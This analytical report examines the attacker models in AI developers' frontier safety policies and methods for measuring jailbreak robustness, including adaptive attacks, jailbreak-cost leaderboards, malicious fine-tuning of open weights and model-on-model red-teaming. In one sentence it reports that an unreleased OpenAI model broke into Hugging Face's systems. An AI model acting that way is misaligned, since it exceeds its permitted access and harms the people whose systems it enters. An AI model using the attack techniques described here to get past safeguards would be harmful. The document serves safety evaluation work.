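The institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, suggests that developers start from rules they already have. If a usage policy forbids people to carry out cyberattacks with a model, for example, the matching requirement is that the developer's safeguards must prevent users from doing so. The institute advises developers to add which threat actors they are considering and what they assume about them. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

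"Safeguards must stop people making biological weapons" is too vague to test. A more useful version might read:

> The assumed attacker has a biology degree, 20 accounts and three months, but no laboratory experience and no access to the model's weights. The model must not raise this person's chance of producing a known pathogen by more than two percentage points above what it would be with a search engine and textbooks. Government weapons programmes are out of scope because they already employ specialists.

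Once a developer has specified its adversary, critics can ask why it chose 20 accounts and not 200, or whether specialists in a government programme really gain nothing from the model. The red team knows how many accounts and how much time it has. If someone with 15 accounts gets past the safeguards in a month, the developer can't dismiss the attack as unrealistic.

The institute's process covers people who use a model through its maker's service, but not theft of the model. A developer therefore needs a separate adversary model for thieves. The two can be very different. For example, a company may plan for a biology student using its chat service and a criminal gang trying to steal the model from its data centre. When a company says it "protects against sophisticated attackers", readers should check which kind of adversary it means.

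### The opponents in four company frameworks

Most large developers describe their opponents in a frontier safety policy, a public document about how they will handle the most dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares three of the best-known policies with an earlier one that made weaker commitments, from xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot.

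| Developer and version | Actors in scope | Left out or postponed | Access assumed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training; well-funded teams, once a model can replace rare experts | Full protection against state-backed teams, which is a recommendation to the whole industry | Ordinary products, or stolen weights | One company can't control the risk from all the others |
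| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices at the "High" level, experts at "Critical" | Safeguard standards for the Critical level | Whatever the release allows, including retraining if the weights are public | The danger must be new compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | For theft: insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | For theft: the strongest state attackers, at the level set for misuse risks | Internal access, or a break-in from outside | An earlier version said some protections lose value unless rivals adopt them |
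| xAI, August 2025 | For theft: a motivated non-state attacker | For theft: states | Theft, and restricted questions put to the model | None comparable |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy's lowest threshold for weapons is reached when a model can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises filters, monitoring and security controls for models that reach it. A further threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Here the opponent is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model matters to this team if it can replace a specialist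 whose expertise only a few hundred people have.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides its opponents in a similar way. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a "novice", someone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human involvement. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines both levels by what the model can do and hardly mentions who is using it. This is sensible when software carries out most of the attack, because the user's skill then matters much less.

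"Novice" describes someone's knowledge of biology, so a novice may still be skilled at jailbreaking. OpenAI allows for this when it measures a model's abilities. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available, to approximate the most that hostile users could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

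OpenAI gives testers less guidance on how well the safeguards themselves must work. It says that they have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its examples of evidence include the success of red teams relative to their resources, which is the right measure for a bounded adversary. But it doesn't specify what adversary budget the safeguards must withstand or what failure rate would be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI has not committed itself to much because it specifies no level of assurance for its safeguards.

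xAI did give a number in August 2025. It would accept a model for release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A number looks stricter than an adjective, but this one depends entirely on who is asking. If a determined person's prompts each had an independent 5% chance, 20 of them would give a 64% chance of at least one answer. If the queries were plain requests with no attempt at disguise, 5% would be a poor score, and if they came from skilled attackers with a week for each query it would be an excellent one.

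The comparison with Google DeepMind mostly concerns theft. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The February 2025 version described the relevant opponent in biology as a "low-resourced" actor, which is close to the novice that other companies describe. For security, Google DeepMind relies on a scale published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation. Level 2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the April 2026 version raises the standard for misuse risks to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state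 groups. The analysis welcomes the change but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Part of OpenAI's description is out of date. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had any. It promised that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in preparation, might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger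 safeguards for release. The 2025 framework was still the latest published version in early December, so readers also need the later announcements to learn which opponent OpenAI assumes for its most capable models.

### Anthropic's 2025 decision, and what has changed

The most detailed early example is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, a report that Anthropic published on 22 May 2025. AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, were the company's names for increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was dangerous enough to need the level 3 safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out.

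Anthropic aimed the new measures narrowly at preventing extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what people could already get without a language model, with an initial focus on biological weapons. The measures targeted universal jailbreaks. Anthropic did not promise to stop a jailbreak that worked on only one question, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

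These limits make sense for the opponent Anthropic had in mind. Someone with basic training who wants to make a weapon will run into dozens of problems over several months, such as an order that a supplier rejects, a culture that dies or a measurement they don't understand. They therefore need a jailbreak that keeps working, and each further use gives the company another chance to notice them. But an expert stuck on a single step might need only one reply, which a defence built around universal jailbreaks could miss.

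The safeguards followed a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still reproduces in its history of the policy. The plan had four layers. Access controls would adapt the protections to the expected users, and filters would check prompts and replies in real time. Slower monitoring would then examine the replies more closely, using a simpler model to scan them and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. If a jailbreak still got through, staff would retrain the filters against it. Anthropic therefore did not rely on the filters alone to stop every attempt, since an opponent would have to get past them repeatedly before the company noticed and responded.

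Under the policy then in force, Anthropic intended to protect the model's weights from theft by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees and states that used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that targeted the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that had state-level backing and could develop new attacks. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

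On 14 May, eight days before the report, Anthropic widened the exclusions to cover all sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision and gave no reason for it in its summary of the change. The timing matters when judging the claim that Anthropic met its own security standard, because the company had just made that standard easier to meet.

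By 2026 Anthropic had kept the level 3 protections as a minimum but changed much of what surrounded them. The company now promises to maintain filters at least as robust as its original ones, and expects to keep people with basic training from becoming significantly more dangerous. It adds that it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". In this report's terms, the company is admitting that it has not shown that its safeguards hold against a worst-case opponent.

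The well-funded team is a stronger opponent than anyone the 2025 filters were built to stop, but Anthropic's plan for that team is less ambitious than its description suggests. Anthropic will apply protections "at least as strong" as the existing ones to a wider range of topics. Its call for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably appears only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Covering more topics doesn't necessarily make a filter harder to break, so Anthropic could carry out its plan and still face the stronger opponent with a defence no stronger than before.

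Insiders also reappear in the same column of recommendations. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue that even employees with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, could not use those systems to cause a catastrophe. It also wants protection against users backed by leading states. Anthropic doesn't commit to achieving either goal on its own, but it has promised narrower measures: research projects on security, comprehensive records of its own AI development, alignment assessments and better red-teaming.

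Anthropic had been paying outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, and one of those promises was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the bounty hunters together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that the company might in future need to stop people more sophisticated than such a programme could imitate, including state-sponsored teams. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison shows that Anthropic can now imitate a stronger opponent than before, but not whether that opponent is as strong as a state, because no state took part.

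### When anyone can retrain the model

All the safeguards described so far depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without the filters, and the developer can't close an attacker's account, count their attempts, or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. An attacker can also train the copy further, first to remove its refusals and then to make it better at the dangerous task. Retraining may therefore give an attacker more help than a jailbreak, which only gives access to abilities the model already has.

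OpenAI's framework matches the test to the access an attacker would have. If the company plans to release a model's weights, its testers should retrain the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the work that August in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They called the method malicious fine-tuning, meaning further training intended to make a model as capable of harm as possible.

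The researchers trained versions for biology and for cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model could browse the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

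OpenAI then compared the retrained models with existing open-weight and closed models. Retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both areas. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these results in its decision to publish the weights.

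The first comparison is an argument that the retrained model was below the High level because it was weaker than o3, which was itself below that level. This argument works if the tests measure the abilities that the threshold is about, if OpenAI was right about o3, and if no attacker could train gpt-oss much better than OpenAI's staff did. The last condition is quite plausible for most attackers in 2025, because few of them could match OpenAI's expertise in reinforcement learning. It becomes less plausible each year that the weights stay public, as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

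"Worst-case" in the title therefore describes a bounded adversary with great skill and an unusually large budget. The test is still far more pessimistic than one that doesn't change the weights, and more useful for deciding whether to release the model. A developer that only checked whether the published model refused harmful requests would be measuring a safeguard that its opponents could remove.

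### Different rules for vetted users

Publishing weights gives everyone the same access. With tiered access, the developer sets different safeguards for the public and for a smaller group of vetted users. A vaccine researcher may need answers that closely resemble the ones a filter should withhold from an unvetted user.

In 2024, Anthropic planned to vet applicants for how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work would be, to compensate for weaker filtering. Its current policy allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users. OpenAI goes further and counts "trust-based access" as one of three ways to show that misuse is under control, alongside safeguards that resist jailbreaks and monitoring that catches people in time. It lists identity checks, usage limits, and wider release in stages. In principle, it would even let some actors retrain a model or hold its weights.

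Suppose a biology filter wrongly blocks 30% of the questions that 5,000 virologists ask. If the developer exempts the virologists, these blocks disappear. But if 40 people with harmful aims apply for the same exemption and the vetting catches 95% of them, two get in and face no filter. The vetting is now the safeguard, with an attack success rate of 5% in this example. It needs its own adversary model, in which the attacker uses a forged university letter rather than a clever prompt.

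Retries matter here as they do with prompts, because rejected applicants may return under new names. OpenAI recognizes a related problem. Its examples of safeguards include identity checks that stop a banned person from opening new accounts at scale, and its examples of evidence include how many accounts a red team can create undetected. A dishonest user may also gain access through an honest one, by stealing a laboratory's password or borrowing it from a colleague. A developer that stops monitoring vetted accounts therefore assumes both that it vetted the right people and that only those people use the accounts.

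Tiered access can improve both error rates at once, because the developer no longer needs one filter to suit both virologists and strangers. The developer can make the public filter stricter and still interrupt legitimate research less often. Tiered access disadvantages people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, such as students, independent researchers and scientists in countries where the developer can't easily check credentials.

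### Whether the reasons hold

In 2025, Anthropic left the most capable states and groups out of its adversary model on the grounds that they don't need its AI models. To support this, Anthropic would have to show that people with the excluded group's skills do about equally well at the dangerous task with and without the model. Tests on novices can't show that. Anthropic promised further testing, which is better than asserting that experts gain nothing, but this reason becomes weaker as models improve. The company's own threshold for novel weapons describes a well-funded team that does need the model.

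The reason is also weaker for theft than for misuse. A state may have no use for a stolen model, but its spies could lose control of the copy, or a criminal group could sell it to people who would find it very useful. To leave a thief out of scope, a developer would have to show that nobody the thief might supply would gain from the model either. An insider's own need for the model is barely relevant, since an insider can sell a company's weights without wanting a weapon.

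**Other tools already give the same help.** The evidence for this claim is a test in which similar people attempt the same task, some with the model and some with the best alternative. The result depends on which alternative is chosen. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as its baseline when it assesses whether a model has reached the High level for biology. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for what a team would otherwise need. A fixed date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. If a novice had a 1% chance of success with old tools, and eight successive models each raised it by a fifth compared with the previous model, the chance would grow to 4.3%, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

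Both companies also allow comparisons with their current rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic requires its board and the trust that helps govern the company to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison, and says it will acknowledge a high absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. These rules are reasonable, but a company still needs evidence that its own model would add little risk, and the existence of a rival's model isn't enough. The rival's model may have weaker safeguards but give less useful answers, or it may be cheap enough to attract people who would never have paid for the company's model.

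OpenAI's retraining study is the best example of a company providing the evidence this reason requires. OpenAI named the alternatives, trained its own model as an attacker would, and reported that biology might have become slightly easier. The evidence is still indirect because the study compared models' scores and did not measure what people accomplished with the models.

The small number of capable groups is reassuring only if each is also unlikely to succeed or would do little harm. A developer would need to estimate how many such groups exist, how often they try and how often they succeed, and consider whether they might share their methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a rough count of about ten groups but no figures for the other factors. It used the count to describe the groups, but excluded them because they would gain little.

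Nobody outside intelligence agencies is likely to have good figures for the most capable groups, and companies may know more than they can publish. Companies have some evidence about less capable opponents, such as the accounts they close, the jailbreaks they detect and how often banned users come back. OpenAI lists jailbreaks found through monitoring as a possible source of evidence. These records count only the people a company caught, so they are least informative about opponents who are careful to avoid detection.

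**Nobody can build stronger protection.** Anthropic's refusal to guarantee anything against attackers who keep adapting is an example of this argument. The argument is well founded for jailbreaks, given the research record on worst-case robustness. For theft, a developer could support it with an outside review of the stronger measures it tried and why they failed. Anthropic has started research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it regards the problem as unsolved but possibly solvable.

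Even if a company shows convincingly that no safeguard can stop a certain opponent, the risk from that opponent is still high, and the company can still choose not to build or release the model. OpenAI accepted this in principle with its 2025 promise about Critical models. The following year, it changed its practices under pressure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring. These measures were directed mainly at its own models, but many of them would also hinder a human intruder. OpenAI was able to add some missing protection once it was willing to accept the delay.

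**Stronger protection is too burdensome.** When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it warned that heavier protections could slow innovation and reduce access. To judge such a claim, readers need to know how much the extra protection costs and how much risk it removes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of work would cost $20 million. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The monitoring would justify its $20 million cost if it lowered the probability of a $200 billion loss by just 1 in 10,000. OpenAI has not said how much its monitoring lowers that probability, but the example suggests that computing costs alone will rarely be a good reason to leave a plausible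 catastrophe out of scope.

Delay is a more serious problem, and it is the basis of Anthropic's main argument, which is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument needs evidence that rivals would catch up, that they would take fewer precautions, and that the safety research outweighs the risk the company adds by continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it is relying on a forecast. In line with the argument, it has committed to delay as necessary if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, although a weakness of this commitment is that Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead. The delay would last until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its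 lead is no longer significant.

None of the three larger developers states in its framework how many more harmless requests it would have to block to stop the next stronger opponent, which is the figure that would matter most to ordinary users. If defending against well-funded teams as well as novices meant refusing another 1 in 10,000 biology questions, the case for leaving those teams out of the adversary model would be weak. If it meant refusing another 1 in 5, the developer would have a real argument for leaving them out, but tiered access would probably be a better answer.

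## Testing a jailbreak defence against opponents of different strength

Even if a framework specifies that the opponent is a novice or a well-funded team, the tester still has to decide what that opponent may try, for how long, and what counts as a successful attack. These decisions can change the measured attack success rate against the same model from almost zero to almost 100%.

### Setting up the test

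The tester begins with a list of harmful requests. If every request states its harmful purpose, the test makes the model look safer than it is, because the wording alone makes the harm easy to detect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes two lists that FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that tests safeguards, used in July 2026. One has 180 technical requests that state no purpose but have little legitimate use, and the other has 180 simpler requests with an obviously harmful aim. Both cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Two specialists rated each technical request, and the researchers revised any that would become innocent if a few words were deleted. A question about how to get a gun for an attack on a crowd fails this check, because deleting the last part leaves an ordinary question about getting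 a gun.

The tester then defines the opponent by filling in the items of the adversary model, and sets a budget in tries, hours or dollars. The tester should do both before seeing any results, because someone who sets the budget afterwards can choose one that ends the test just before the first successful jailbreak.

Next, somebody has to grade the answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, too many to grade by hand, so it used three automated graders. One scored how fully an answer complied, another checked whether it addressed the request, and the third scored how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed all three. FAR.AI's staff also graded 600 answers by hand. By their judgement, the automated graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and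 missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the attacker is a program that learns from the graders' scores, it may also learn to fool the graders instead of the defence. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

The last step is to plot success against effort. The curve runs from someone who tries once, at the left edge, to someone who spends the whole budget, at the right. If it is still rising at the right edge, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. A request that nobody unlocked in 40 hours should go into the data as "more than 40 hours". Recording it as 40 would make the defence look weaker than it is, and leaving it out would make it look weaker still. Repeating the test also helps, since an attack can have a high success rate and still fail to reproduce consistently, as Xu, Hu and colleagues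 (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research.

### Four tests of one defence

The easiest test for a defence to pass uses direct requests, which imitate a user who asks for something harmful in plain words and gives up when the model refuses. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests. When the FAR.AI researchers added the same short text to each request, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%. The attack worked in every threat domain they tested, and anyone can copy a text like this.

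A fixed list of known attacks represents an attacker who copies published jailbreaks. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a benchmark that sends the same requests with and without publicly known jailbreaks and reports the drop in safe responses, which it calls the resilience gap. Calculated the same way, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap would be about 99 percentage points in the worst case. A small gap can be misleading on its own, though. A model that responds safely to 50% of direct requests and 45% of disguised ones has a gap of only 5 points because it already does badly on direct requests.

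If a defence fails against a fixed list of attacks, that is strong evidence that it is weak. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes a single attack text that low-skilled people could reuse without changes for many requests. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defence is strong, because the developer may have trained it on the same or very similar attacks.

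An adaptive attack removes that advantage. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with programs that propose an attack, measure how well it works and revise it. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rearrange or mark parts of the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed mainly at jailbreaks, it reached 100%. The best of four separate filters let through 71% of adaptive attacks, and the other three let through more than 90%.

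Ten of the 12 defences mainly address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. The study therefore provides more evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they followed each defence's original test and those tests differ.

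Tests of a defence called MELON isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. MELON runs an agent twice and checks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

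Skilled people did better still. More than 500 took part in the researchers' online competition. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, known attacks never succeeded, the automated adaptive attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants succeeded in every case. A case counted as a success if any participant solved it, so one person working alone would presumably have scored lower.

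Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a defence meant to stop everyone. But a developer worried about impatient amateurs also needs to know whether an attack takes a minute or a day, which this study can't show. Its attack on filters also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a provider could hide from outsiders. The researchers accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

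### The price of breaking four leading models

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI tested all 1,500 on the flagship models that four companies offered in mid-July 2026. To save money, it first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. It tried those that succeeded on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that met the same threshold again on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

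| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, picks combinations at random and never learns which ones work. None of the attacks adapted to the model's answers. FAR.AI left adaptive methods for a later version because they cost much more to run, although they can work well against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a test with fixed attacks, the same kind of test that many of the 12 defences had passed before Nasr and colleagues retested them.

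Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. The expert's list was half as long as the random one but contained about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chance that a given combination would succeed rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so someone who did might do better.

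The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attack, but more effectively. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of the two attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Random search takes little effort and may therefore be a good way to find a safeguard's weak points, even though its success rate is far below what a skilled person could achieve there.

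The exact prices are less certain than the order of the models. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable, giving less weight to near-duplicates. In the median domain, an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests before paying for a full check would spend $164 on Grok and $393 on Gemini. Without the quick trial, the attacker would spend $925 on Grok and about $3,300 on Gemini. The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the estimate with quick trials cyber costs $206, more than any other domain in which Grok had a universal jailbreak.

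The announcement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain", but the technical report found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. The automated graders may have missed some, however. In the sample that FAR.AI's staff graded by hand, the automated graders missed a third of the successful biology answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, which is below the threshold. The graders can't have missed that many every time, because ten expert combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

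FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try another company's model, so everyone's security depends on the weakest one. An attacker with that choice only has to pay the lowest price in the table. This assumes that the cheapest model to break gives useful enough answers. The leaderboard measured whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate.

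### When one model attacks another

Attackers can also use an AI model to write and revise their prompts, and their success then depends partly on that model's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They retrained 22 open models to stop refusing to help with attacks. For each of 50 harmful requests, an attacking model had up to 25 tries with each attack method, and the researchers kept the result of the method that did best against the target.

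More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost in a straight line with their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects. More capable targets were usually harder to break, and success dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. The researchers described the relationship for each target with a logistic curve. If s is the success rate, x the attacker's score and y the target's, all as fractions between 0 and 1, then

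ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + b × [ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(y/(1 − y))]

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 0 and b = 2, chosen here for illustration, an attacker that scores 60% would succeed 12% of the time against a target that scores 80%. If they swapped roles, the success rate would be 88%.

A safeguard can therefore get weaker without anybody changing it, as attackers gain access to better models. Developers should record the date and the attacking model for each jailbreak test, and repeat the test when a much stronger open-weight model appears. Panfilov and colleagues used the same curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as the models they test improve. They treat a person's ability as fixed, so the forecast doesn't apply to people who use AI to help them attack.

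A model's general ability only roughly predicts how well it resists jailbreaks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. In FAR.AI's tests, random combinations of old jailbreak tricks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both were their makers' flagship models.

### What scores per attempt measure

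Some published benchmarks leave out the budget and report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, does this for chemical and biological weapons. In its November 2026 reports, an attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%. By the retry formula, 50 independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success on chemical weapons to 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon.

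These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in earlier GPT models. An attack that works on 40% of requests falls below FAR.AI's 75% threshold and isn't counted, but it would greatly increase a break rate per attempt. The count is more relevant to someone who needs a reliable assistant for months, while the rate per attempt is more relevant to someone who needs one answer.

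Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one that ended on 27 November, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest to break of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. In another set of its competition figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of those people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, so skill may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who plans for the best attackers needs results for each person as well as the average over messages, which doesn't show these differences.

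Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the first more weight. An advantage of this method is that it penalizes models for refusing harmless requests. One of the index's five parts tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques.

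However, a combined score can't be converted into an attacker's chance of success. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7%. A model that refused 90% and answered 98% would get the same score, but it would let through ten times as many harmful requests. Readers concerned with a particular opponent need the separate rates.

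### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test of a few thousand requests can measure a break rate of 1% or 2% quite well, but it will usually miss the one-in-a-million failures that appear after release. Jones and colleagues forecast these rare failures by looking at how close other requests come to causing them. They distinguished aggregate risk from the risk of the worst single query.

Their method first estimates each request's chance of producing the failure. A tester can send the request many times and count the failures or, if the failure is a specific text, calculate the model's probability of producing it. Most of these chances are tiny. The tester then measures how the largest chance grows as more requests are sampled, and extends that trend to the number of requests expected after release.

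For example, suppose that the worst of 100 requests has a chance of 10^−5 and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, to 60% of its former size, while the number of requests grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, it will be 1.8 at 10,000 requests, 1.08 at 100,000 and about 0.65 at a million:

| Requests | Largest chance of failure among them |
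|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

In the test of 1,000 requests, the defence failed on none of them more than once in a thousand tries. The forecast for a million requests is that it will fail on at least one of them more than a fifth of the time. If p is the highest chance of failure on any one request, −ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many cases. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

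The forecast depends on a few extreme measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 requests had a chance of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million would fall from 22% to 11%. The forecast also assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the sample. This is reasonable for ordinary users whose habits change slowly, but much less so for an attacker who has invented a new kind of request.

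### What "no jailbreak found" means

If a tester makes n independent tries and none succeeds, the true success rate p may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a result would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no success in 3,000 tries can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%.

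As with the filter that missed 1 prompt in 1,000, that rate would still give a persistent attacker a 95% chance of success in another 3,000 tries. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 1%, the tester would need to show that the success rate is at most about 1 in 300,000 per try, which takes about 900,000 tries without a success. Meeting this standard for an attack of any length takes about 300 times as many tries as the attack itself.

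Independent tries are hard to get. If the 3,000 tries consist of 30 techniques with 100 requests each, and each technique tends to work on nearly every request or almost none, the test is closer to 30 independent tries than to 3,000. The tester can then say only that fewer than about 10% of techniques of this kind work.

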